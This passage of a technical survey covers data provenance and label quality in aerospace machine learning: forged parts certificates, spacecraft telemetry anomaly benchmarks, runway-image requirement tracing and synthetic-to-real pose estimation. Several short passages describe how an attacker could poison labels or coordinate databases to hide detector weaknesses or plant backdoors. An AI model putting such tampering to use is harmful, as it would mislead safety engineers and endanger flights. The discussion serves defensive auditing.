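The fraud came to light in 2023, when an airline asked the French engine manufacturer Safran to verify a certificate. Safran recognised it as a fake and alerted the authorities. GeekWeek's *60 tys. fałszywek. Części trafiały do Airbusów i Boeingów. Jest wyrok*, a Polish report, identifies the airline as TAP Air Portugal and says that the part didn't fit the engine. Airlinergs credits a TAP engineer with exposing the fraud. Routine paperwork had missed it for more than four years before the physical mismatch and the check with Safran revealed it.

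British and European regulators issued safety notices on 4 August 2023, and the FAA followed on 21 September. Airlines around the world grounded aircraft, and the industry lost an estimated £39.3 million. American Airlines alone lost about £23 million on repairs, replacement engines and idle aircraft, according to Fox News' *Man sentenced for selling fake airplane parts for popular engine*.

Zamora pleaded guilty to fraudulent trading in December 2025. On 23 February 2026, Southwark Crown Court in London sentenced him to four years and eight months in prison. He is also barred from serving as a company director for eight years. According to the Serious Fraud Office's case page *AOG Technics Ltd* (2024), updated on the day of the sentence, proceedings to recover the profits are continuing.

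Zamora wanted to sell parts, not attack machine learning, and there is no evidence that his certificates affected a trained model. But the same false records could mislead a model that predicts how long parts last.

Suppose a used part has already made 12,000 flights, but a forged certificate lists it as new, and it fails after another 3,000. The training data then gives its life as 3,000 flights instead of 15,000, and the model may learn that this type of part wears out quickly. If the model assesses another used part with a forged certificate, it receives an age of zero and may predict too many remaining flights. The flight recordings are accurate in both cases. The NGAFID labels rely on a similar assumption, since Yang and Desell treat the aircraft as having new parts after a repair.

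An outlier filter would be unlikely to find forged certificates, because a forger tries to make them look ordinary. An airline's digital signature wouldn't help either, since it would only show that nobody had changed the scan of the forgery. A manufacturer's signature would protect better, though a fraudster could still reuse an unaltered copy of a genuine certificate for other parts. The certificate therefore needs to list serial numbers, or quantities for small parts, and the manufacturer has to be able to confirm the sale.

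An allowlist of suppliers could also fail. AOG Technics sold to repair companies and other parts suppliers as well as to airlines, so its name might not appear in the purchase records of the airline that used the part. To find the affected training data, the airline would have to trace each part back through every seller, then find the engines it was in and the flights those engines made with it. The airline should keep those flight recordings but mark the part's age and origin as "unknown" until somebody verifies them.

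Airlines can look for forged certificates before a part turns out not to fit, by picking certificates at random and asking the manufacturers to confirm them. If 1% of the certificates are forged, checking 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one, by the same arithmetic as for rare events. If only 0.1% are forged, it takes about 3,000 checks for the same chance. One seller's forgeries may be such a small share of all certificates that a random sample misses them, so the airline should also check a few from every supplier.

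## Spacecraft telemetry: how anomaly labels are made and checked

Engineers cannot remove and inspect a suspect part from a satellite in orbit, so they label spacecraft faults using telemetry, logs of commands sent from the ground, and reports of past incidents. NASA published a dataset labelled this way in 2018, and the European Space Agency (ESA) published a much larger one in 2024.

### NASA's incident reports

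NASA's data comes from the Soil Moisture Active Passive satellite (SMAP) and from Curiosity, the rover of the Mars Science Laboratory mission (MSL). When an unexpected event puts either spacecraft at risk, its operators write a report. Hundman, Constantinou and colleagues (2018) looked up every telemetry channel that these reports discussed. A channel is the series of readings from one sensor or status indicator. If the problem was visible in a channel, they marked by hand when it began and ended. *Detecting Spacecraft Anomalies Using LSTMs and Nonparametric Dynamic Thresholding*, their paper, lists 105 anomalies in 82 channels from 47 reports.

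These labels cover only problems that somebody noticed and wrote up. When several anomalies looked very similar, the researchers kept only one to make the set more varied.

For each channel, the test used about five days of data, from three days before the main anomaly to two days after it. A neural network trained on the preceding two days predicted the next reading, and the detector raised an alarm when the prediction errors became unusually large. An alarm counted as correct if it overlapped any part of a labelled anomaly. The best version found 84 of the 105 anomalies (a recall of 80%) and raised 12 false alarms, so 87.5% of its alarms were correct (its precision).

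Hundman and colleagues warn that this precision is too optimistic, because every channel in the test had an anomaly within five days. The detector raised twelve false alarms in roughly 400 days of single-channel data. At that rate, the 700 or so channels in their trial with SMAP's operators would produce about 20 a day. They found that investigating even a couple of false alarms can deter engineers from using the detector, so they made it less sensitive on channels that raised too many.

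### Wu and Keogh's criticism

In *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, Wu and Keogh (2020) examine several widely used collections, including NASA's, and argue that most of the test series have at least one of four flaws.

Many anomalies are too easy to find. Wu and Keogh estimate that in about half of the NASA series, the anomaly differs from the normal readings by many orders of magnitude. In others, a fluctuating reading suddenly freezes, so a program can find the anomaly by looking for three identical values in a row. They estimate that perhaps 10% of the series are even mildly challenging. They also tested every series in a collection from Yahoo and solved 316 of 367 with one line of code each. They tuned that line to each series, so it wouldn't necessarily work as a monitor on a spacecraft. But a high score on such easy data is weak evidence that a complicated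 detector is any good.

Some anomalies are unrealistically long. In each of the NASA series D-2, M-1 and M-2, one continuous anomaly takes up more than half of the test data. This matters most under a common scoring rule called point adjustment, which gives a detector credit for a whole anomaly if it flags any reading in it. Suppose a series has 1,000 readings and the last 500 are anomalous. A detector that flags ten readings at random will almost certainly hit the anomaly. If five of the ten hit it, the detector is scored as having 500 correct detections and five false alarms, for a precision of 99% and a recall of 100%.

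Some labels appear to be wrong. In the Curiosity series G-1, a reading freezes three times in nearly the same way, but only one of the freezes is labeled. Wu and Keogh found nothing in the dataset's documentation to justify the difference, though they accept that its creators may have had information that does. The creators might have left out the other two labels on purpose, under the rule of keeping only one of several similar anomalies. Even then, a detector that finds all three freezes is scored as raising two false alarms.

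Finally, anomalies tend to come near the end of a series, because recording often stops when a system fails. A program that always flags the last reading can therefore score well. Wu and Keogh show this with Yahoo's data and say it also applies to NASA's. The flaw may be less serious in NASA's data, since the five-day windows should put the start of the main anomaly about 60% of the way through.

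They recommend abandoning the old collections, which they think are almost certainly impossible to fix so long after their creation. In their own archive, each test series has exactly one anomaly, which they often confirmed with separate evidence. In one case, they labelled a subtle irregularity in a pulse signal as an anomaly because a simultaneous heart recording showed an abnormal beat. Other researchers have tried to correct existing data. *PaAno* (2026) drops point adjustment and uses TSB-AD, a general benchmark from 2024 whose creators corrected inconsistent labels.

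### ESA's two missions

*European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry* (Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues, 2024) describes ESA-ADB, a benchmark meant to avoid these flaws. ESA's spacecraft operations engineers built it with machine-learning specialists. They annotated data from three missions but left the third out of the benchmark, mainly because its data had many gaps and only eight anomalies, all easy to find.

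| | Mission1 | Mission2 |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 14 years | 3.5 years |
| Channels | 76 | 100 |
| Channels with anomaly labels | 58 | 47 |
| Readings | 775 million | 777 million |
| Anomalies | 118 | 31 |
| Rare nominal events | 78 | 613 |
| Communication gaps | 4 | 0 |

To keep the missions anonymous, the team renamed the channels, rescaled the readings and stretched the timeline by a secret factor. Outsiders therefore can't check a label against the date of a known solar storm, although ESA can reverse the changes.

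The two missions have 149 anomalies in total, but Kotowski and colleagues report 148. *Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Spacecraft Telemetry on Edge Devices* (2026) repeats the lower number. The difference is trivial, and anyone can check the total by counting the events in the public files.

The team started from ESA's own anomaly reports, which usually gave only approximate times and a few of the affected channels. The reports also often left out familiar problems, so the machine-learning specialists searched the whole recording for suspicious events. They and the engineers marked each affected channel separately, taking particular care with the start times. The end times are less reliable because a long disturbance may fade gradually.

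The team then revised the labels in several rounds. The specialists ran detectors on the data to find events that the annotators had missed. One of these, id_24 in Mission1, lasted just over 24 hours. On three days, many detectors reacted to small gaps caused by changes in the sampling rate, but the team decided that these were normal and did not label them.

Detectors can help find only certain kinds of event. If the engineers and all the detectors missed an anomaly, its data is still labeled normal, and a better detector's correct detection counts as a false alarm. Kotowski and colleagues consider some wrong labels inevitable in so much data. They invite corrections and plan to release updated versions.

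### Faults and planned events

A rare nominal event is an unusual change that the operators planned or expected, such as a manoeuvre, a calibration or an eclipse. An anomaly is unplanned and unwanted. The two can look the same in the telemetry. For example, a reset is a rare nominal event if the ground commanded it and an anomaly if nobody did. In Mission2, an uncommanded anomaly, id_618, comes directly before a similar commanded event, id_609.

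These labels therefore depend on the command record as well as the telemetry. If a command were missing from the record, an annotator could mistake a routine reset for a fault. Someone who added a false command could make a fault look routine without changing the telemetry.

ESA's engineers would accept an alarm the first time a type of rare nominal event occurs, but not when that type occurs again. None of the detectors in the study could learn this distinction, so the main results count rare nominal events as anomalies.

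### Scores and results

The first half of each mission is used for training and the second half for testing, so a detector never trains on data recorded after its test data. Kotowski and colleagues rank detectors on one quality at a time, in order of importance to operators. Finding anomalies without raising false alarms comes first, followed by naming the right subsystems and channels. Repeated alarms, timing and the length of the alarm only break ties.

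The first quality is measured with the F0.5 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

F0.5 = 1.25 × P × R ÷ (0.25 × P + R)

The F0.5 score gives precision more weight than recall because false alarms are burdensome. A precision of 90% and a recall of 50% give a score of 0.78, while swapping the two percentages gives 0.55.

Under NASA's overlap rule, a single continuous alarm gets perfect precision and recall because it overlaps every anomaly. ESA-ADB therefore multiplies precision by the share of normal time without an alarm, which is zero in this case.

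The F0.5 scores in the NASA paper also seem to contain a mistake. For SMAP, precision and recall were both 85.5%, so the score should be 0.855, but Hundman and colleagues give 0.71. All their scores fit the formula if 0.5 replaces 0.25 in the denominator, so they probably forgot to square the 0.5 there. Their best overall result should be 0.86 instead of 0.71. A later detector that scored 0.80 on the same data would look like an improvement but would be worse.

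The table shows the ESA-ADB detector with the highest F0.5 score for each mission, on a small subset of channels and on all channels. Each cell gives precision, then recall.

| Test data | Best detector | All events | Anomalies alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission1, 6 channels | Telemanom-ESA-Pruned | 99.9%, 42.4% | 99.9%, 86.2% |
| Mission1, all channels | Telemanom-ESA-Pruned | 5.0%, 87.0% | 3.2%, 90.9% |
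| Mission2, 11 channels | Windowed iForest | 95.1%, 94.0% | 0%, 0% |
| Mission2, all channels | GlobalSTD5 | 20.3%, 97.2% | 0.1%, 16.7% |

This version of Telemanom, the detector from the NASA paper, ignores small prediction errors. Windowed iForest flags short stretches of data that are easy to separate from the rest. GlobalSTD5 flags any reading more than five standard deviations from the channel's average.

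Windowed iForest gets an excellent score on the 11 channels of Mission2, even though it found none of the four anomalies, because almost all the events there are planned changes that cause large, sudden jumps. The main score understates Telemanom's performance on the six channels of Mission1. Telemanom found 25 of the 29 anomalies and ignored most of the planned events, as operators want, but the score counts each ignored event as a miss. When all the channels are included, every detector raises an overwhelming number of false alarms.

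The anomaly-only results for Mission2 rest on very few cases. Kotowski and colleagues count nine anomalies in the full test set, but every recall they report for it is a multiple of one sixth. Some of these values, such as 16.7% and 50%, are impossible with nine anomalies, so the scoring may have included only six.

Several groups have published work on the benchmark in 2026. Allegrini and Pompei (2026), in *A Hierarchical Ensemble Pipeline for Anomaly Detection in ESA Satellite Telemetry*, train models for individual channels, combine their outputs and report strong results on unseen data. *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection* (2026) compares detectors that learn from labels with detectors that don't, and notes that many operators still rely on fixed alarm limits. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) claims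 to match or beat supervised detectors without labels, starting from a mission's second month. Operators could then use a detector without first spending years on annotation, but somebody would still have to label the test data. Scores from different studies are comparable only if the researchers used the same channels, label version and event categories.

### What to record about a label

ESA's public label file has four columns: event identifier, channel, start and end. A second file gives each event's class, subclass, category and type. Developers can use these files to score a detector, but they need more information to judge whether a label is right. The table lists what a lineage record should add, using event id_24 as an example. The annotators classed that event as rare and nominal because it came from a temporary change in operating conditions, although no command had caused it.

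| Entry | For id_24 | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator | Who noticed it and who confirmed the cause | Rechecking the same person's other labels |
| Evidence | The log entry for the change in conditions | Checking the label without relying on the signal |
| Guideline version | The definition of a rare nominal event at the time | Finding labels to review if the definition changes |
| Disagreement | Whether anyone called it an anomaly, and why | Scoring detectors separately on disputed events |
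| Corrections | When the team added it, and in which dataset version | Finding models and scores that used the old labels |

The record should include each annotator's original answer. If two engineers call an event an anomaly and a third disagrees, a file with only the final label makes the decision look unanimous. The record should also state whether an annotator saw a detector's output before deciding, because the output could influence the answer, as with the NGAFID users' ratings.

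Much of this information is easiest to collect when the event happens. Kotowski and colleagues recommend a standard system for reporting spacecraft anomalies in a form suited to machine learning. It would give annotators better evidence than maintenance notes or incident reports written only for other engineers.

### How a correction changes the score

Suppose someone reviews the three freezes in G-1 and finds that all were faults. Detector A had raised an alarm for each freeze, and detector B had raised one only for the labeled freeze. Neither had raised any other alarms.

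| Detector | Labels | Correct alarms | False alarms | Missed faults | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Original | 1 | 2 | 0 | 33% | 100% | 0.38 |
| A | Corrected | 3 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| B | Original | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| B | Corrected | 1 | 0 | 2 | 100% | 33% | 0.71 |

Correcting the labels alone reverses the ranking of the two detectors. An operator relying on the original labels would have chosen B and missed two out of three faults.

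The reviewer needs evidence beyond the signal to make this correction. If the command record showed that operators had caused the other two freezes on purpose, the original labels would be right and A would have raised two false alarms.

### Wrong labels in the test set

Wrong labels in the training set can make a detector worse, but a few among many correct ones may do little harm, and a reliable test can reveal the damage. If the test labels are wrong, the developers may have no other way to notice the problem. The worst case is the same mistake in both sets. For example, if annotators mark every freeze as normal, a detector can learn to ignore freezes and still get a perfect test score. The developers would then not discover the flaw until the detector missed a freeze on a spacecraft.

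Small test sets make each label more important. With only four anomalies, as in the 11-channel test for Mission2, missing one lowers recall by 25 percentage points. With the 55 anomalies in Mission1's full test set, it lowers recall by 1.8 points. An attacker who wants to hide a weakness in a detector may therefore need to change only one label. Reclassifying a missed anomaly as a rare nominal event would remove it from the anomaly-only score. (ESA's competition on finding backdoors, which a later section describes, used models poisoned with ESA-ADB data.)

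The dataset team should sign the test labels separately from the training labels, with a key that the detector's developers don't have. Developers should publish their detectors' alarms as well as their scores, so that others can recalculate the scores after a label correction. ESA-ADB's code already includes a script that rescores a trained model without retraining it.

Reviewers should also check some randomly chosen periods that have neither labels nor alarms, because checking only alarms can't reveal an anomaly that every detector missed. As with forged certificates, a random sample can miss rare errors. If 11 of the roughly 1,280 days on Mission2's stretched timeline had missing labels, reviewers who examined 300 randomly chosen days would miss all 11 about 5% of the time.

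## Runway images: tracing each picture to a requirement

Developers of an aircraft camera system can choose which pictures to collect or generate, whereas satellite operators have to work with whatever telemetry their spacecraft send. A reviewer can therefore ask the developers why each picture is in the training set. Banks and Ashmore (2019) argue in *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning* that the developers should answer by pointing to a requirement.

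In conventional software, engineers break a broad requirement into low-level requirements, which are precise enough for a programmer to turn into code. In machine learning nobody writes these, so Banks and Ashmore treat training data as an abstract form of them. Under DO-178C, low-level requirements must be accurate, consistent and traceable. Banks and Ashmore derive nine similar demands on training data, including that it serves the intent of the broader requirement, is free of bias, is sufficient and doesn't contradict itself.

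Banks and Ashmore give the example of a fictional drone that uses acceleration, height and airspeed to decide whether it has landed on a rough strip. A very smooth landing on wet ground can produce almost the same readings as flight, because water reflects the altimeter's laser badly and the accelerometers barely react. The dataset then contains two nearly identical examples with different labels. Both labels are correct, so the drone may need another sensor to tell the two cases apart. They also want the dataset to include examples in which one sensor has failed, and they include tests for data poisoning among the checks on correctness.

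Their short position paper doesn't try the nine demands on a real dataset. The analogy is also limited, because a written requirement gives a rule for every case it covers, while a labelled picture gives the answer for one case and the model has to generalize to the rest.

### The runway sign classifier

In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) apply a similar idea to a system that finds and identifies airport signs with a forward-facing camera. They assign level C to the version in their study, which could alert the pilots or brake automatically if the aircraft was about to pass a holding position without the controller's approval. A simpler version that only shows signs to the pilots needs level D, and one for fully autonomous taxiing would need level B or A.

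To reach level C, the researchers use two neural networks with different designs, built by different people in different programming languages. A monitor accepts an answer only if both networks name the same sign and place it in roughly the same part of the picture. All the pictures come from flight simulators, FlightGear for one network and X-Plane for the other, and the researchers keep the two datasets in separate repositories, which limits the damage from a poisoned file in one of them. But both datasets follow the same written requirements, so a condition missing from the requirements may be missing from both datasets, and both networks could then make the same mistake.

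The requirements specify pictures from three airports (San Francisco, Boston and San Diego), in four kinds of weather and at four times of day. They also set three ranges each for the distance to the sign, the camera's height and its sideways offset. None of them covers pictures taken at night.

The researchers' DataTrace tool links these requirements to the pictures:

1. While preparing the data, the developers tag each file with the conditions it shows, such as FOG or DUSK.
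2. DataTrace fetches the written requirements from the system where the team manages them.
3. It stores links between each requirement and the files with the matching tag.
4. It produces a traceability matrix, which lists the files for each requirement, and a chart of how many there are.

The links work in both directions. A reviewer can start from "foggy weather" and open the 96 pictures that are meant to satisfy it, or start from a picture and find out which requirements justify it. These are some of the counts in the published matrix, for a dataset of 552 images:

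| Requirement | Images with each tag | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | Fair 228, rain 108, fog 96, snow 48 | 480 |
| Time of day | Dawn 180, morning 156, dusk 144, afternoon 72 | 552 |
| Distance | One tag for all images | 552 |
| Camera height | One tag for all images | 552 |

The weather counts fall 72 short of the total. Either 72 images have no weather tag or the printed counts contain an error. Dmitriev and colleagues don't comment on the gap. The matrix also has a single tag for distance, so it doesn't show whether all three distance ranges have pictures.

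Covering every combination of conditions is a bigger problem. The requirements allow 3 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,296 combinations, so the 552 images leave at least 744 uncovered. Some gaps are reasonable. For example, 108 combinations involve snow at San Diego, where it almost never snows. The developers could exclude those in writing, but 1,188 combinations would remain for the 552 images.

The matrix depends on correct tags, so reviewers checked a sample of the images against the requirements. They can check a FOG tag by looking at the picture, but they need the simulator's settings to tell whether the camera was 1.2 or 1.4 metres above the ground. Dmitriev and colleagues don't report how many images the reviewers sampled or how many wrong tags they found. By the rule of three, even if 60 sampled images were all tagged correctly, the error rate could still be about 5%.

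### A coverage table with 60 cells

A coverage table makes such gaps easier to see. Suppose a runway detector's operational design domain has four visibility classes, three lighting conditions and five distance bands up to six kilometres, which gives 4 × 3 × 5 = 60 cells. The table below describes a hypothetical dataset of 6,000 images. Each entry shows the number of images, then the number of distance bands, out of five, with at least one image.

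| Visibility | Day | Dusk | Night | All images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 3,200 (5 of 5) | 700 (5 of 5) | 400 (5 of 5) | 4,300 |
| Haze | 900 (5 of 5) | 150 (4 of 5) | 40 (2 of 5) | 1,090 |
| Rain | 400 (5 of 5) | 60 (3 of 5) | 0 (0 of 5) | 460 |
| Fog | 130 (2 of 5) | 20 (1 of 5) | 0 (0 of 5) | 150 |

Of the 60 cells, 23 contain no images, although the average is 100 per cell. Checking one condition at a time would miss these gaps, because every visibility class and lighting condition has at least 150 images.

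Collecting pictures on ordinary flights tends to produce this pattern, because pictures come in sequences. If each approach supplies 30 images, 6,000 images come from only 200 approaches. If 1% of approaches are in fog and 10% are at night, and the two are independent, one approach in 1,000 is in fog at night. The chance that 200 approaches include none is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%. Each cell should also list the number of approaches and runways, because a hundred frames from one landing show only one runway on one day.

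A cell can be empty for a good reason. In fog that limits visibility to 500 metres, no camera can capture a runway four kilometres away. The developers still shouldn't delete the cell, because the detector needs such pictures to learn to report that no runway is visible.

A dataset could fill all 60 cells and still not cover the real world, because every picture might show a dry runway through a clean lens. Adding three surface conditions (dry, wet and snow-covered) would raise the number of cells to 180, and such a dataset would fill only a third of them. Ten conditions with four values each would give 4¹⁰, or about a million cells. A more practical rule is to require every pair of values from different conditions, which here means 45 × 16 = 720 pairs. This would miss a failure that needs three conditions together, such as low sun on a wet runway with worn markings.

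The table will omit any condition that nobody has thought of. Developers can look for missing conditions by examining failures on real flights and add a requirement and new pictures for each one they find. The added pictures can no longer serve as an independent test.

### LARD and its requirements

LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection) is a public dataset of runways seen from an approaching aircraft. *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) describes the first version, which has 14,433 training images of 32 runways, all rendered from satellite imagery in Google Earth Studio. The test set contains about 2,200 rendered images of 79 other runways and 103 frames from online videos of real landings, usually filmed in the cockpit.

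The main requirement is an approach cone, a set of limits on the aircraft's position and orientation. The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles (about 150 metres to 5.6 kilometres) from its aiming point on the runway, within 4° of the centreline, and on a descent path between 2.2° and 3.8°. Pitch, roll and yaw have limits too. Other requirements are clear daylight and a fully visible runway.

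*How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) explains the origin of the daylight requirement. Google Earth Studio couldn't render bad weather or realistic night scenes, so the researchers restricted the operational design domain to what it could render. This restriction is legitimate if pilots won't use the system in rain or at night. But a team can complete a trace by removing requirements as well as by adding pictures, so reviewers should also read the history of the requirements. In the 60-cell table, the rendered images would all belong in the five cells for clear weather by day.

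Cappi and colleagues plotted the aircraft positions and found that they covered the whole cone. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, checked instead whether each image was inside the cone. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images they examined (64%) were. This may be because Ducoffe and colleagues generated the images by adding random variation around the middle of each range, and such variation sometimes exceeds the limits. If five values each independently stayed within their limits 91.5% of the time, all five would do so in 0.915⁵, or 64%, of the images.

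A trace therefore has to work in both directions, from requirements to images to find gaps, and from images to requirements to find images that no requirement calls for. Dario and colleagues removed the images outside the cone before training. They couldn't check the daylight requirement this way, because LARD's metadata doesn't include weather or lighting. They also made test images with artificial fog, blur and noise, and point out that a check based on the aircraft's position can't detect these changes.

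### Labels from map coordinates

LARD's label is the position of the runway's four corners in the picture. For rendered images, a program calculates it from the corners' geographic coordinates and the camera's position, direction and field of view. An object w metres wide at a distance of d metres straight ahead covers about

p = f × w ÷ d

pixels, where f depends on the camera. In LARD's second version, images are 1,024 pixels wide and the field of view is 60°, so f = 512 ÷ tan 30° ≈ 887. The table shows what this means for a runway 45 metres wide and a corner coordinate that is wrong by three metres.

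| Distance | Width of the runway | Error in the corner |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 m | 6.7 pixels | 0.4 pixels |
| 1,000 m | 40 pixels | 2.7 pixels |
| 280 m | 143 pixels | 9.5 pixels |

The error is obvious only close up, so reviewers should sample pictures taken near the runway. An error of 26 metres, as at Kathmandu, would shift the label by more than half the runway's width at any distance.

Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026), in *LARD 2.0*, found that errors of a few metres are common. They started from an open database of runway corners, which was often inaccurate. The same coordinates also correspond to slightly different places in different map services and simulators. They therefore built a separate coordinate database for each source:

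1. They rendered a view from directly above each runway threshold.
2. They reviewed the pictures and discarded runways with missing or unclear markings.
3. They labelled the threshold markings in 500 pictures by hand and trained a model to find them in the rest.
4. They converted the corner positions in each picture back into geographic coordinates.

A trained model supplies the coordinates behind every later label, so the lineage record should include the model's version and its 500 training images. The coordinate databases also need protection. Someone who altered one runway's corners in the database for the dataset's first version before labelling could shift the labels of about 450 training images without changing the images themselves. In the second version, the same change to one source's database would affect about 30 images. Comparing the five databases might reveal a large shift,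 but not one of a few metres, because they already differ by that much.

### Five sources of synthetic pictures

The second version has about 110,000 images of runways at 260 airports. They come from three map services (Google Earth, Bing Maps and ArcGIS) and two flight simulators (X-Plane and Microsoft Flight Simulator). The simulators can produce bad weather, but the researchers used only clear conditions so they could compare all five sources.

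The plan was for 30 pictures per runway from each source, or about 147,000 for 980 runways. Quality control removed roughly a quarter, including pictures whose camera position was inside a hill. Airports in mountains may have lost more pictures than others, so the developers should redo the coverage table after cleaning.

Bougacha and colleagues trained 11 detectors on different combinations of five sources. The detector trained on all five did best on average. The one trained only on X-Plane did well on X-Plane pictures but poorly on the others, probably because it had adapted to that simulator's textures and runway models. The runway sign classifier may have the same problem, since one of its networks was trained only on X-Plane, although signs may transfer more easily than runways.

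Another experiment shows how much a requirement can affect a score. The researchers trained one detector only on runways for which the aircraft was within the approach limits, and a second on those runways plus others for which the aircraft was slightly outside the limits. The second detector found 95% of the 8,178 runways in this outer group, while the first found 57%. But when only runways within the limits counted as correct, the second detector's average precision (a score from 0 to 1) was 0.87, compared with 0.97 for the first, because every extra runway it found counted as a false alarm. Before choosing the labels, a developer has to decide whether the detector should report runways when the aircraft is outside the limits.

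### Performance on real landings

All the test pictures were synthetic, so these scores don't measure how well the detectors would work on a real approach. Ducoffe and colleagues included real frames to measure the drop in performance from synthetic to real pictures, but published no detector results. Dario and colleagues left the real frames out of their tests. Bougacha and colleagues mention, without giving scores, that another group tested a detector called YOLO-RWY separately on LARD's synthetic, ordinary real and difficult real pictures and reported significant gains.

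Separate scores for real and synthetic images matter for the same reason as separate scores for flights affected by interference. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) combines both kinds of image in one test set of 2,315, of which only 103, or 4.4%, are real. Even a perfect score on the real images would be weak evidence, since they show only 38 runways. The next section describes laboratory tests with spacecraft models, which measure the loss in performance from synthetic to real images more directly.

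The American company Xwing relied mainly on images from its own flights. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) describes a level C runway detector trained on 23,442 real images and 5,000 synthetic ones. It had an average precision of 0.89 on 4,067 real validation images. That result doesn't measure what synthetic training alone would achieve, and the scoring is stricter than in the comparison above.

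Xwing's certification test set contains only real images, 3,488 of them from nine flights. The requirement is at most one failure in 10,000 approaches. Demonstrating that by counting successes would take about 30,000 approaches without a failure, so Durand and colleagues estimate the failure rate from test cases spread over the operating conditions. In their example, which they stopped early, the estimate was 58 times the limit. They suggest several remedies, including using the detector only within two nautical miles of the runway.

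### Map imagery and online video

Xwing can trace a picture to its own camera and flight, but LARD's developers can trace theirs only to a map service or a video website.

For a rendered picture, the second version's scenario file records the airport, the runway, the camera's position and direction, the simulated date and time, and the coordinate database. Together with a hash of the finished image, the file is a good record of how the developers made the picture, but it doesn't show when a satellite photographed the runway or whether the airport has repainted it since. Ducoffe and colleagues warn that Google doesn't disclose how it combines and adapts satellite images, and that this processing may introduce artificial patterns. The developers should also keep the image files, because the map service may update its imagery, and the same scenario file could then produce a different picture.

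For an online video, the developers can record the address, the uploader, the permission to use it, the time of each frame and a hash of the downloaded file. These details trace a frame to its video, but the video itself may not be genuine, since an uploader could edit a landing or pass off a simulator recording as real. The LARD videos also come without the camera's specifications or the aircraft's position, so the researchers had to mark the runway corners by hand. If somebody can identify the flight, recorded position broadcasts could confirm that the aircraft landed on that runway at that time, but not that the footage is unaltered.

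These sources are still useful for research, where even 103 real frames help. But for a certified system, developers should test on pictures from cameras and flights they control.

### What the model learned

A trace records why a picture is in the dataset, but not which part of the picture the model uses. LARD's rendered pictures have a watermark, which users should remove by cropping 300 pixels from the top and bottom. If a developer forgets to do this and then adds unmarked pictures without runways as negative examples, the detector may learn to treat the watermark as a sign of a runway. Every picture would still meet its requirement, and a synthetic test set with the same watermark would not reveal the mistake.

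Cappi and colleagues propose sorting the contents of a picture by how much the detector should depend on them. The runway's shape and main markings are essential. Tyre marks and the control tower can help, but the detector should also work without them. The colour of the surrounding vegetation should make no difference. Developers can then check the detector using methods that estimate which parts of a picture influenced its answer, or more directly by removing the tyre marks and running it again.

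DataTrace links written requirements to pictures, but nobody can trace a picture further to particular parameters in the network. Dmitriev and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their own trace. They examined 23 certification objectives that apply at level C but not at level D. They could justify five of these, including some on traceability and test coverage, only by having two networks and a monitor.

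Durand and colleagues conclude that tracing the training data may not be critical for certification. Many different models can come from the same data, so they would certify the finished model by its performance on a protected test set. They still recommend hashing and versioning the training images as good practice. Their argument is persuasive for ordinary errors if the test set represents the conditions of use. It is much weaker for backdoors, which a test set of ordinary landings won't reveal, so investigators would still need the history of the training images.

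## Spacecraft pose estimation: from rendered images to real ones

The simulator-to-reality gap is the accuracy a model loses when it moves from synthetic images to real ones. The runway studies above don't measure it directly, but researchers have measured it for a similar task in space. A spacecraft that refuels a satellite or removes debris has to know the target's position and orientation, together called its pose. A dead satellite can't transmit its pose and may carry no markers to aim at. Engineers often prefer to estimate the pose with a single camera, which is small, light and uses little power.

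Few spacecraft have flown close to another. *SPEED+* (Park, Märtens and colleagues, 2021) explains that the existing photographs of any one satellite show few angles and lighting conditions, and that most lack accurate pose labels. A rendered image has an exact label because the program set the satellite's pose. Developers therefore train almost entirely on rendered images, and the model may not process a real one until the mission.

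### The SPEED+ images

SPEED+ is a public dataset for measuring what happens then. All its images show Tango, a satellite from the PRISMA mission.

| Set | Images | Source | Lighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 47,966 | Rendered | Simulated |
| Validation | 11,994 | Rendered | Simulated |
| Lightbox | 6,740 | Laboratory photographs | Diffuse, like sunlight reflected from the Earth |
| Sunlamp | 2,791 | Laboratory photographs | Direct beam, like the Sun |

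In a laboratory at Stanford University, one robot arm holds a half-size model of Tango and another, on a ceiling rail, holds the camera. Twelve tracking cameras follow infrared markers on both, and the robots record the positions of their arms. The researchers calibrated the two systems together and calculated each pose label from their measurements. At close range, the labels are accurate to within millimetres and less than a degree. Farther away, the position can be wrong by about a centimetre. At ten metres, for example, a 0.1° error in the camera's calibrated direction shifts the position label by 10 m × tan 0.1° ≈ 1.75 cm.

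The researchers generated 10,000 poses and divided them at random among ten lighting setups, seven with light boxes and three with the lamp. They then edited the photographs, because a model might use the laboratory equipment visible in them to guess the pose. In the lightbox images, they replaced the background with stars or with pictures of the Earth from a weather satellite.

They also removed 260 lightbox images and 209 sunlamp images by hand. Most of the rejected lightbox images had a visible gap between the satellite and the new background. Some of the rejected sunlamp images had so much glare that a person couldn't even roughly estimate the pose. Glare this severe may also occur in orbit, and a good sunlamp score doesn't show that a model can handle it.

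The rendered images use the camera values measured in the laboratory and cover the same range of positions as the laboratory images, so SPEED+ mainly measures how a change in appearance affects accuracy. Accuracy could fall further on a mission where the satellite also appeared at unexpected distances.

### Scoring a pose

Stanford and ESA used SPEED+ for a competition from October 2021 to March 2022. Participants estimated a position t̂ and an orientation q̂ for each laboratory photograph. The orientation is a quaternion, a set of four numbers that describes a rotation. If the true values are t and q, the errors are

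position error = |t̂ − t| ÷ |t|

orientation error = 2 × arccos |q̂ · q|

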